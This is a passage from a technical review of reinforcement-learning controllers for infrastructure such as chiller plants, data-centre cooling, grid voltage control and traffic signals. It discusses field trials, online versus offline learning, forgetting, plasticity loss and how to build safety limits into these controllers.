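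It is also unclear from the public record whether this was reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and their description would fit ordinary prediction followed by a search. But in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper from DeepMind and Google, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call their reinforcement learning algorithm "similar to" the one in the data centres. Whether it was depends on what the networks learned to predict. If they predicted the energy used over a period in which the controller kept making decisions, the prediction is a Q-value, and retraining on the results gradually improves the policy. If they predicted only the physical effect of one setting, the system was closer to model predictive control.

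### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

Luo and colleagues give far more detail about their own controller, BCOOLER. They tested it with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, at two sites where it ran the chiller plants. A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning and passes the heat to a separate loop of condenser water, which outdoor cooling towers then cool. BCOOLER's 12 possible actions include the chillers' temperature setpoints, the condenser-water flow, and the number of pumps and towers to run. The reward is the negative of the plant's energy use.

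Each day, the software retrains ten neural networks on the data gathered so far. The networks have the same design but start from different random values, so they tend to disagree most about situations with little data. Each one predicts 25 quantities over the next 15 minutes. One is the average power, and the other 24 are the highest or lowest values of measurements that have limits, such as a water temperature. Every five minutes, the controller then goes through these steps:

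1. It generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings, all within the limits on the settings themselves.
2. It runs each combination through the ten networks and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their predictions.
3. It discards any combination that might push a measurement past its limit.
4. It usually picks the combination with the best energy prediction, but sometimes explores a less certain one.

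The building management system checks the result and can modify it before it reaches the equipment.

For an action $a$, let $\mu_E(a)$ and $\sigma_E(a)$ be the mean and standard deviation of the ten energy predictions, and let $\mu_c(a)$ and $\sigma_c(a)$ be the same for a measurement with an upper limit $u$. The action survives the third step only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

In 95% of decisions, the controller exploits what it has learned by choosing the surviving action with the lowest value of

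$$\mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$$

In the other 5%, it explores by drawing a surviving action at random, with probability

$$P(a) \propto \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\mu_E(a) - \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)]\big)$$

Luo and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The controller penalises uncertain actions when it exploits and favours them when it explores.

This invented example has three candidates and one limit, a maximum water temperature of 45°F (about 7°C). The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

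| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature plus margin (°F) | Score when exploiting | Score when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | 405 | 395 |
| B | 390 ± 20 | 44.2 ± 0.6 | 44.8 | 410 | 370 |
| C | 370 ± 10 | 44.7 ± 0.5 | 45.2 | discarded | discarded |

The controller discards C, which has the lowest predicted power, because its predicted temperature exceeds the 45°F limit once the margin for uncertainty is added. When exploiting, the controller picks A, because the networks' predictions vary less for A than for B. When exploring, it picks B about 56% of the time and A about 44% (if $\beta$ applies to power in kilowatts). Overall, it would choose B in roughly 3% of decisions. If B turned out to use only 370 kW, the networks could learn this at the next retraining, and the plant might save 30 kW whenever similar conditions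 returned.

Exploring in 5% of decisions means about 14 exploratory actions in a full day. These have to pass the same filter as any other action, and most candidates are close to the current settings, so large jumps are uncommon. However, the filter depends on the networks' accuracy, and its margin of one standard deviation is thin. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that spread, an action that only just passed the filter would still break the limit about 16% of the time. All ten networks also learn from the same data, so their predictions can be similar and still be wrong.

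BCOOLER also used hand-written rules for one important decision, how many chillers to run. Frequent starts and stops are bad for chillers, so the plant allowed this number to change at most once every two hours. The networks' predictions covered only the next 15 minutes and couldn't show whether one fewer chiller would be enough for two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore let the learned part choose only the other settings.

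### The two live trials

One trial took place at a university, where the plant cooled several campus buildings. The other was in a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, control alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's existing rules for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover, since the previous controller would still be affecting the plant. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

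BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is much stronger evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison because both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season. Tennessee could have run this kind of trial on I-24. Trane had tuned its rules while preparing the sites, so the baseline was reasonably good, and savings at a typical plant might be larger. However, the trials ran between the cooler and warmer seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, because equipment running close to full capacity leaves few choices to optimise. Savings over a whole summer could have been smaller.

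BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would later measure. It could guarantee the first group because the software never proposed a forbidden setting, but it could only predict whether it would meet the second, which also depended on the weather and the building's occupants. In one trial's results, it sometimes broke some of these limits, about as often as the old rules did. The paper's statement that it saved energy "while satisfying system constraints" is therefore too strong, though BCOOLER seems to have been about as safe as the controller it replaced.

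Some of the violations came from limits that were too tight for either controller. The building managers had never had to write down every limit in mathematical form, and some of their constraints conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action. In other cases, the researchers noticed that the old rules were using settings BCOOLER wasn't allowed to choose. They worked with Trane to relax such limits during the project. This was sensible, but it means BCOOLER's safety record partly reflects people adjusting its constraints as problems came up.

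If BCOOLER found no permitted action, or broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the plant automatically went back to its old rules. The researchers or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. In each case, it stayed off until a Trane operator turned it back on.

### Learning from a plant that keeps changing

The researchers began with less than a year of records from the old rules, which were of limited use for training. The rules always produced the same settings in the same situation, and some settings never changed. If a plant has always kept its condenser water at one temperature, its records can't show what colder condenser water would do. The early networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. Their predictions were accurate on old data but useless for control, because they didn't change with the settings.

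The usual measures of prediction error didn't reveal this problem, so Luo and colleagues wrote what they call model unit tests. Each test changes one setting in a recorded moment of real operation, keeps everything else the same, and compares the change in the prediction with what engineers would expect. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. A network that predicts no difference in either case fails.

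The researchers worked out a few dozen such relationships from engineering knowledge and the plant's own data. They averaged the errors into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they cut the inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50, even though this sometimes made the ordinary prediction error worse. (They don't say whether each day's retrained model had to pass before taking over.)

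The model still failed to learn some relationships, including how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use. The researchers then trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation and dropped the data from the old rules, although they had about ten times as much of it. This is an argument for exploration on live equipment. They had no accurate simulator of the plant, so they could learn the effect of an unfamiliar setting only by trying it. Exploration was also slow, at around 300 data points a day.

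Meanwhile, the plant was changing. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually made the chillers less efficient, until a cleaning restored their efficiency at once. Temperature readings drifted from their true values over months, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Engineers also changed the software that passed BCOOLER's commands to the equipment several times during the trials.

BCOOLER learned to compensate for some of the sensor errors. In one case, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The water could be no warmer than 45°F at the main sensor, but setting the chiller to 45°F produced a reading of 43°F there, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F instead, which saves energy but depends on the error staying the same. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water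 at 47°F, 2°F over the limit. The local checks might catch this, but otherwise the problem could last until the networks had enough new data to learn the new offset between the sensors.

Frequent retraining is a reasonable response to changes like these, but the trials don't show how much it helped, because they compared BCOOLER only with the old rules and not with a frozen copy that was no longer retrained. Savings increased over time, and Luo and colleagues list more training data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for optimisation as possible reasons. Testing different versions side by side would have taken more time than they had, partly because conditions kept changing. To measure the value of daily retraining, operators could rotate control among the old rules, a frozen BCOOLER and a retrained one, probably for a year or more.

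### A policy trained on old records

A later deployment suggests that a cooling controller can save energy without exploring on live equipment. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% from a system that Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran in a production data centre in China, which hosts servers for a large video-sharing website. The team used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy entirely on existing records rather than in a simulator or on the real system. They had 20 months of data from one server room and 15 months from another.

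Like BCOOLER's records, these covered only the narrow range of settings that the old controllers had used. To deal with this, the team built some physics into the training. They first trained a model of how heat moves through the room, using the positions of the sensors and air-conditioning units, and required its predictions to be consistent when run backwards in time. If the model predicts that an aisle will warm by half a degree in the next step, it must also predict a half-degree fall when run backwards from the warmer state. This rules out many relationships that fit the records by chance. The training also penalised the policy for choosing actions far from those in the records.

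The policy set the fan speed and water valve of each air-conditioning unit every five minutes, so it had more control than BCOOLER, which mostly chose setpoints. To avoid sudden changes, the software averaged each command with the previous four. The policy saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the valves slightly. A fan's power use is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a 10% slower fan needs about 27% less power.

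The data centre's operator let the policy control four units per room at first, then six, then all ten or eleven. The results are the units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use:

| | Old controllers, May 2024 | Policy on 4 units, May | Policy on 6 units, September | Policy on all units, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.3–4.4% | 3.6–3.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Room B | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

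The design is weaker than BCOOLER's alternating days. The May figures come from periods of several hours that the team picked because their server loads were similar. The largest savings, 20% over one day in room A and 21% over a little more than two days in room B, are relative to the old controllers' performance about six months earlier. Two other comparisons also favor the policy. Relative energy use fell in both rooms when the policy took over all the units, while server load and water temperature stayed steady. In room B, the policy also did better at every level of server load during a 14-day run than the old controllers did in the following two weeks.

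The percentages also apply to a small part of the data centre's energy use. With all the units under its control, the policy saved about 12 kW in two rooms whose servers draw about 1,200 kW. The figures exclude the chillers that cool the water. The team found no noticeable change in the water pumps' speed or the incoming water's temperature, but did not report the chillers' electricity use.

The safety record is good but short. In more than 2,000 hours, the team observed no violation of the 25°C limit in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air. If violations happen independently at a constant rate, a clean record of that length is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about one every four weeks. The policy also had no hard temperature limit. For each sensor, training subtracted a penalty proportional to

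$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,T - 25}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature in °C. This comes to less than 0.01 at 20°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. A warm aisle is therefore something the policy can trade against energy. The team acknowledges that such penalties may not be enough in unusual conditions. On a small test system with 22 servers, two other learned controllers kept energy use low but did badly on the temperature limit.

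The deployed policy didn't learn from its own operation during these tests. The team suggests collecting new records and retraining every few months, whereas BCOOLER retrained daily, yet the percentage savings were at least as large as BCOOLER's. The two systems controlled different equipment and replaced different controllers, so their savings aren't directly comparable. But the result weakens the case for daily learning on live equipment, at least in server rooms, where the load is fairly steady.

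Meta made a similar choice for its data centres. Its engineers explain in *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) that using a policy learned online risks breaches of service requirements and "even thermal unsafety". They instead train a policy for airflow setpoints offline, using sensor records and simulations of conditions the data centres haven't yet experienced.

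Detailed accounts of live operation like these are uncommon. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms for learned cooling control have advanced further than the evidence from their deployment.

### The Jiangsu control-room prototype

The closest equivalent for power grids is a voltage controller that engineers installed in a control centre in Jiangsu, China, in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of the controller on the high-voltage grid around the city of Zhangjiagang. The grid has 45 substations, five power plants and about 100 lines.

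Every five minutes, the prototype received a snapshot of the grid from the energy management system, and an SAC agent calculated a voltage setpoint for each power plant in less than 20 milliseconds. The agent had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 per unit and line loadings within their limits, while reducing the energy lost in transmission by at least 0.5%. These limits applied to the grid's state at that moment, and the paper doesn't describe testing whether the new settings would also keep the grid N-1 secure.

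The "periodic online training" that Diao and colleagues describe was periodic retraining in the terms used here. Several training processes ran in parallel. Some used stored snapshots, and one continued training the best existing model on newer data. Twice a week, the engineers updated the models, and the one that performed best went into use. In every case, the agent tried its actions in a power-flow simulator of the type the control room already used, so a bad exploratory action did no harm. BCOOLER's designers didn't have this advantage.

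Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the system collected 7,249 snapshots, about 60% of the five-minute intervals in that period. The agent found valid settings for 99.41% of them, which leaves about 43 failures. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its limits. The agent's settings corrected the problem completely in 1,014 of these and reduced it in the other five. Transmission losses fell by 3.64% on average. (This is a share of the losses. If a grid loses 2% of its power in transmission, the saving is about 0.07% of the total.)

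However, these effects were calculated with a power-flow program, and the paper gives no evidence that any generator received the agent's setpoints. The engineers describe their results as "numerical simulations" in a real-time environment. They also mention a separate pilot project, still under way at the time, to apply learned voltage control "in a closed-loop form" in one small zone by switching capacitors, which raise the voltage, and reactors, which lower it. The prototype was deployed in that it ran on live data in a working control centre, but the published results are from open-loop operation.

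Each snapshot shows the grid as the existing controls had left it, so the agent always started from settings it hadn't chosen. In closed loop, it would start from the results of its own previous action, and any error could carry over. Consecutive snapshots are also very similar, and six weeks in one winter contain few unusual events. The results are good evidence that the agent can improve ordinary operating conditions on this grid, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a storm or the loss of a major line.

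### What grid operators use now

Recent public documents from and about grid operators mostly describe research, funding and plans. Staff of RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO helped write the *RL2Grid* benchmark, which Marchesini and colleagues published in 2025. Their involvement shows that the operators take the idea seriously, but a benchmark is a research tool, not a control-room product. The 2022 proposal from engineers at RTE and the Dutch operator TenneT allowed a learned agent only to advise.

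The situation in the United States looks similar. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to help manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up the studies needed to connect new projects. In October 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its work. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, describes a keynote that called for "responsible optimism" and asked how AI fits into an industry bound by regulatory compliance. (Khan is PJM's chief strategy officer, and an RTO is a regional transmission organisation.)

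None of these documents describes a learned policy that can change a transmission grid without an operator's approval. Such a system may still exist, since operators may not publish details of their control-room software. State Grid, for example, could have put its closed-loop pilot into regular service after 2020. But grid control has no public record comparable to BCOOLER's, in which a learned controller and a conventional one took turns running the same live equipment.

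## What goes wrong when a controller keeps learning in service

A frozen policy can fall out of date when the system it controls changes, as BCOOLER's chillers did when they collected dirt. Thermal resistance and fan efficiency, for example, shift as a data centre ages or receives new hardware (*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations*, 2025). On a power grid, switching or an outage can change the pattern of data that a learned model receives (*PowerModelsGAT-AI*, 2026). Retuning a system by hand also has risks. During a planned cooling upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore in October 2023, a manual configuration error caused overheating and disrupted banking services (Li, Wang and colleagues, *DCoPilot*, 2026).

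The best evidence that continual updating helps in infrastructure comes from forecasting. In *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026), forecasters that kept learning were consistently more robust than static ones across 95 energy sites. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) ran a small neural network through 18 months of records from a hotel. The network predicts temperatures five minutes ahead and adjusts its weights slightly after every set of readings. Starting from random weights, it converged within a week, with an average error of 0.37°C for the air-handling units and 0.11°C for the smaller fan-coil units.

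Forecasting is easier than control because a forecaster gets the correct answer five minutes later whatever it predicted, while a controller gets feedback only on the action it took. A forecaster's errors also do no harm until something acts on them.

*Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) tested adaptation at 16 simulated junctions whose traffic alternated between a balanced pattern and one dominated by west–east traffic. When the signals stopped learning at the first shift, waiting times rose quickly and kept oscillating. Signals that kept learning, and could measure approaching traffic as well as queues, also did badly at first but soon recovered. However, the signals that stopped learning had trained on only one traffic pattern. Kwesiga and colleagues found that a policy trained on three patterns coped with most unfamiliar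 traffic without further learning, so the 2020 result is partly evidence against narrow training.

### Exploring on live equipment

A controller that learns in service has to try actions whose effects it can't yet predict, and the public bears the results. BCOOLER made about 14 exploratory choices a day, or 5% of its decisions. The 67 speed-limit controllers on I-24 make about 193,000 decisions a day, so at the same rate they would make about 9,600 exploratory choices a day.

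*Counter-Dyna* (2026) shows how much the learning method matters by comparing two heating controllers with equal training time. One also trained on a learned model of the building and appeared to converge by the sixth episode. The other, which learned only from direct experience, showed no sign of converging and repeatedly broke its comfort limits. Its average cost was lower only because it let temperatures go outside those limits, so reports of savings can mislead if they leave out violations.

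For these reasons, researchers usually train building controllers in simulators. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of the studies had applied their controller to a real building. Su and colleagues add that some safe-learning methods do not reliably enforce limits early in training, so controllers using them must first train in a simulator. This training makes the first weeks of service safer, but when the plant changes, the controller's estimates for rarely used settings become outdated, and it has to try those settings again.

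### Learning from data that the controller produced

A learning controller also generates its own training data, and its choices limit what that data can reveal.

Ali and colleagues had this problem with a second component of their hotel system, which sets the cooling valves' positions. They trained its first version in a simulator built from the building's logs. The old controller had opened the valves when rooms were hot, so hot rooms and open valves were correlated in the logs. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's effect. In a hypothetical case where rooms in the logs average 25°C with the valve 80% open and 22°C with it 20% open, a policy trained on that pattern would close the valve to cool the room.

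The second version learns directly from recorded sequences of valve positions and the temperatures that followed, which Ali and colleagues describe as "always correct about causality". That claim is too strong, because the records show what happened only for the positions the old controller chose, in the conditions in which it chose them. If a crowd entered a ballroom just as the valve opened, the records could show the room warming up even though the valve was cooling it.

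*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports the opposite problem, too little variation in the data, from a month-long field test in a house. Every midnight, the learned controller adjusted a simple thermal model of the house and the weights it gave to comfort and energy. Most of these parameters did not converge, partly because normal operation produced uninformative data. When a house stays near 20°C, it is hard to estimate how quickly it would cool if the heating stopped. Larger temperature swings would have produced more informative data but made the house less comfortable.

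Some errors persist because a controller that underrates an action avoids it and collects no evidence that would correct the estimate. Early experiences can also receive too much weight, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), because the stored record fills gradually and training draws on the first entries more often than on later ones. A cooling controller that started work in a mild spring could therefore be slow to adjust to summer.

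### Forgetting rare conditions

Training a network on new data can destroy a skill it learned from older data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is serious for infrastructure because the conditions most likely to be missing from recent data, such as ice storms and major outages, are often when a good controller matters most.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulation on four parking layouts in turn, with 500,000 steps on each. The PPO agent, which discards its data after each update, lost most of its ability to park in the first layout soon after training moved to the second. So did an agent that learned a model of its surroundings.

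SAC did better because it trains on a replay buffer, which here stored the latest million steps. Its performance on the first layout began to fall around step 1.25 million, when that layout's share of the buffer had shrunk from half to a quarter. When Nolle and colleagues mixed all four layouts throughout training, every method learned them about as well as it had learned each one separately. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four, and the forgetting came from the order of the data, which in service depends on the weather and the public.

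One remedy is a large buffer, but the time it covers depends on the system. A million records would cover more than nine years for a single controller that acts every five minutes, but only about five days for the 67 controllers on I-24. Operators could also reserve space for rare events. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* uses a similar method for predicting power flows, mixing old cases with new ones during each update. However, old records may describe a pump or road layout that no longer exists.

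Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Even with the best settings, it helped only a little in the parking test, reducing the average drop in PPO's success rate on earlier layouts from about 90 percentage points to 76.

A controller can also lose safe behavior it has learned. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated running robot to stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained a leg. The table gives the share of earlier progress that each method had lost when a condition returned, and a total score for breaking the limit. Lower is better for both.

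| Method | Designed to | Progress lost | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | neither remember nor stay safe | 24% | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | remember | 24% | 6,423 |
| CPO | stay safe | 59% | 496 |
| CPPO-PID | stay safe | 24% | 577 |
| Safe EWC | do both | 18% | 393 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that staying safe and remembering are fundamentally in tension. Their figures support this only in part, because CPPO-PID lost no more progress than PPO with EWC and had less than a tenth of the violations. In a harder test with a robot arm, safety instead conflicted with completing the tasks. CPO completed 85% of them, while Safe EWC had far fewer violations but completed only 14%.

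The most relevant finding for infrastructure is that violations rose just after each change, even though the safety limits stayed the same. A learning grid controller may therefore be riskiest just after an outage. Real systems could be harder than these tests, in which the software signalled to the agents when conditions had changed and the limits applied only on average, whereas a power line's thermal rating is much stricter.

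### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. It used a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. Standard PPO had learned to walk well by the first change, but its performance got worse with each change.

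PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant (almost always inactive), and its weights had kept growing. Continued training could therefore make a controller worse even in unchanging conditions.

The survey of reinforcement learning for economics cites work in which standard networks lost all plasticity within a few million updates. An infrastructure controller could reach that number. Ali and colleagues allow their valve controller up to 10,000 updates a night, or about 3.7 million a year. Other features of their design could protect it, but a test lasting a few weeks wouldn't show whether those features work.

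The *Nature* paper largely preserved the robot's ability to learn by giving new random weights to a few of the least-used units as training continued. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports success with a different method over 1.2 billion steps of simple video games.

Other recent work suggests that plasticity loss is less severe when change is gradual. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) found this on four benchmarks in which networks learned from labelled examples, not from rewards. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) slowly varied the mass of simulated robots and found that methods that protected old knowledge, including EWC, outperformed methods that reset parts of the network, including the one from the *Nature* paper.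 *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that noise could speed up plasticity loss on harder control tasks but help preserve plasticity on easier ones.

The best remedy therefore depends on whether the change is gradual or sudden, and infrastructure has both. BCOOLER's chillers, for example, foul slowly and then change abruptly when they are cleaned. None of these plasticity experiments used a power grid, a road or a cooling plant, so it is hard to say how serious loss of plasticity would be there. Engineers can also avoid the problem by training a new network from random weights on the stored data, which should be practical for the small networks that many controllers use.

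### Neighbours that adapt to each other

When several controllers learn at once, each one's environment changes as the others learn. Suppose the voltage on a street is 2% too low, and two learned controllers can each raise it. Each learned to add 2% while the other was idle, so together they overshoot by 2%. At the next update, each cuts its contribution to zero because the other's is enough, and the voltage is 2% too low again. The cycle repeats as long as both make full corrections at the same moment. If each moves only halfway towards its new best setting, both go from 2% to 1% and stay there. Updating them in turn would also stop the cycle.

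In the 2020 traffic study, having all 16 signals learn at the same time seemed to be only a minor obstacle. The paper warns that a signal which learns to shorten its own queue may send more traffic to the next junction, and says this effect should be clearer in more complex networks. The test used one-way streets and simple Q-tables, so it is weak evidence about a real city. All the signals also used the same learning method and had the same kind of goal, whereas batteries and solar inverters on a real grid can have different owners who don't coordinate their updates.

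### False data in the training record

A frozen policy may act badly until someone repairs a faulty sensor, but a learning controller can go on acting badly after the repair. If a dead detector reports an empty side street, for example, leaving that street at red appears to delay no one, and every update reinforces that error. With the learning rate of 0.1 used in the earlier Q-learning example, 20 updates move a table entry 88% of the way to a false value. Correct readings can reverse this, but only if the controller returns to that state and tries the action again.

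Imprecise data can badly hurt a controller's performance. The 2020 traffic study compared signals that sorted queue lengths into ten levels with signals that used only four. After one change in traffic, total waiting time was up to three times as high with four levels, because the coarser readings made different situations look the same and the signals took longer to readjust. Deliberately falsified data, which this comparison did not test, could do more harm.

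Ali and colleagues protect their temperature forecaster with five checks, which handle missing readings, impossible values and faulty calculations, and cap the size of each update. They argue that one corrupt set of readings can move each weight by only a small fixed amount, however large the error, and that later genuine readings will push it back.

That helps protect against a brief glitch. But a thermometer that reads 2°C too high can stay within the permitted range and push 288 updates a day in the same direction. The cap limits how fast the network's behavior shifts in response to the false reading, but not how far it eventually shifts. The same is true of deliberate tampering that stays within plausible values.

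Engineers can recover from bad data more easily when they retrain from stored records, because they can delete the faulty period and train again. With online learning, the bad data has already changed the controller's weights, so the practical choice is to restore a copy saved before the fault. That requires knowing when the fault began, and it discards everything the controller has learned since.

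### Why evidence expires

Even without learning, it takes a long time to show that a serious failure is rare. Suppose the I-24 controllers ran for six months without one particular failure. If the chance of that failure is $p$ per decision, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent decisions is $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely can be excluded at 95% confidence, so the limit is where

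$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a record with no failures still leaves room for up to three failures in a period of the same length. The controllers make about 35 million decisions in six months, so six months without a failure puts the limit at about one failure in 12 million decisions. At 193,000 decisions a day, that is one failure every two months. Making decisions more often doesn't reduce the number of failures that could occur in a given period. Showing that a failure happens less than once a year takes three years without one.

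The calculation assumes the decisions are independent, but decisions made 30 seconds apart on the same road aren't, since one snowstorm affects thousands of them. If the failure happens only in ice storms and there were four that winter, the relevant sample size is closer to four than to 35 million. A clean record would then be compatible with failure in as many as 53% of ice storms.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Changes in traffic and weather already make this only roughly true, and an update to the policy can make it false. In the Q-learning example, correcting a single table entry by 0.7 was enough to change the controller's choice. In a neural network, every correction also slightly changes the values for other states, including some that haven't occurred for months.

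Strictly, then, a clean record counts only for the version that earned it:

| Time between updates | Failure rates that one version's clean record can exclude |
|---|---|
| One day | above three a day |
| One week | above three a week |
| Six months | above one every two months |
| Three years | above one a year |

This is somewhat pessimistic, because most updates change little and earlier versions' records are still relevant. But combining the records requires an assumption about the updates. Suppose each weekly update has the same independent chance of introducing a fault that would show up within the week. Then 26 updates without such a fault rule out, at 95% confidence, only chances above about 11% per update. An operator could therefore see no such faults for six months and still face a one-in-ten risk from the next update.

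A mathematical proof that a network never chooses a forbidden action has the same limitation. It applies to one set of weights, and someone has to redo it when the weights change. Evidence about the parts that stay the same remains valid. The I-24 action mask, for example, works the same way whichever policy it is applied to.

### Alternatives to learning online

The simplest alternative is to train the controller on a wide range of conditions before deployment. This takes longer, but the extra training happens in a simulator. Kwesiga and colleagues' policy for three traffic patterns took about 1,250 simulated hours to stabilise, compared with about 500 for the policy trained on one. The resulting policy stays fixed, so evidence about it accumulates. However, designers can train it only for changes they anticipate, and they may not think of a particular pump fault or road layout.

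A fixed policy can also adapt if it receives better information about current conditions. The 2020 traffic study provides good evidence for this. Signals that measured only queues used the same table entries for two traffic patterns, so learning one pattern overwrote what they had learned about the other, and they had to relearn it when it returned. Signals that also measured approaching traffic could distinguish the patterns and didn't have to relearn, which suggests that the relearning was largely due to the missing measurement.

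Cui, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Voltage Control*, use short-term forecasts of electricity demand in a similar way. They also prove that their controllers are input-to-state stable, which roughly means that limited disturbances produce only limited deviations. They tested the design in case studies with load data from a real distribution system. Data from recent steps can help too. For example, the hotel valve controller takes its last 20 steps (100 minutes) as an input.

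Li and colleagues take this idea further for data-centre cooling. They train a network in advance to produce a complete control policy from a description of the server room and its temperature limits. In a simulated 40-day test, the limits changed on day 14 and the number of servers on day 28. Agents that had to retrain after each change exceeded the temperature limits by up to 4°C, while the new system stayed within 0.1°C. The comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage, because the old agent stayed in control during a ten-day retraining period. Data centres plan new server installations, so a sensible operator would have a replacement policy ready. The generated policies are reliable only within the range used in training, which in one set of tests was 100 to 150 servers and temperature limits from 22 to 27°C. But engineers can test policies from across that range before they enter service,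 which they can't do with the future versions of an online learner.

If the equipment changes unexpectedly, some retraining is unavoidable. Periodic retraining lets engineers clean the data, include past emergencies and test a fixed candidate before approving it. Ali and colleagues' valve controller retrains every night, and software scores each candidate on data from Sundays excluded from training. The training also penalises actions that differ much from the current policy's. This limits the change in any one night, but each approved policy becomes the new reference point, so small changes can still add up over months. The controller has so far run only in open loop, on 104 units, and its effect on comfort and energy use has not been measured.

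Retraining every night also leaves each version with almost no operating record. It is better to match the retraining schedule to how fast the system changes. If dirt takes months to affect a chiller, a new policy every few months is probably enough, with an extra one after a major repair. Online learning is worth its risks only if important changes happen faster than engineers can retrain and test a policy, and a fixed policy couldn't handle those changes even with broader training or better measurements. None of the infrastructure studies discussed here demonstrates such a case.

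## Safety requirements built in before deployment

Engineers who train a policy offline can try to make it safe before it controls anything. They can change what training rewards, restrict the policy's form, or analyse the finished network mathematically. The methods differ greatly in what they prove, and the most widely used ones prove nothing about any single day of operation. (Runtime filters, which check each action during operation, are a separate safeguard.)

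### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks a limit. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), for example, starts with voltage and current limits that must hold at every step, then turns them into a weighted penalty because hard limits leave the agent little room to explore early in training. The server-room policy in China treated its 25°C limit similarly.

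With a penalty for breaking the limit, the policy will still break it whenever it gains more than the penalty by doing so. Suppose that overloading a line for an hour would avoid €2,000 of redispatch. A penalty of €1,000 an hour would not prevent the overload, and a penalty of €3,000 would prevent it only until a day when redispatch costs €5,000. Even a huge penalty leaves some risk, because the policy weights it by the probability of an overload. At €1 million per overload, a 0.1% risk adds an average penalty of only €1,000, so the policy will take that risk to save €2,000.

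Su and colleagues explain that the weight is hard to choose in practice, because the policy ignores the limit if the weight is too low and becomes overly cautious and stops exploring if it is too high. Training is also imperfect, so a network may badly underestimate the penalty in situations it has rarely met. Malik (2026) argues in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* that a separate runtime filter is a better route to safety than increasingly complex rewards.

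### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process counts violations separately from the reward. Each step has a cost $c$, such as the minutes of overload, and the expected total has a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected discounted reward, as before. Engineers can now state a limit in physical units instead of guessing a penalty weight. According to Su and colleagues, the most common way to solve this problem in power systems is Lagrangian relaxation, which combines the two quantities into one:

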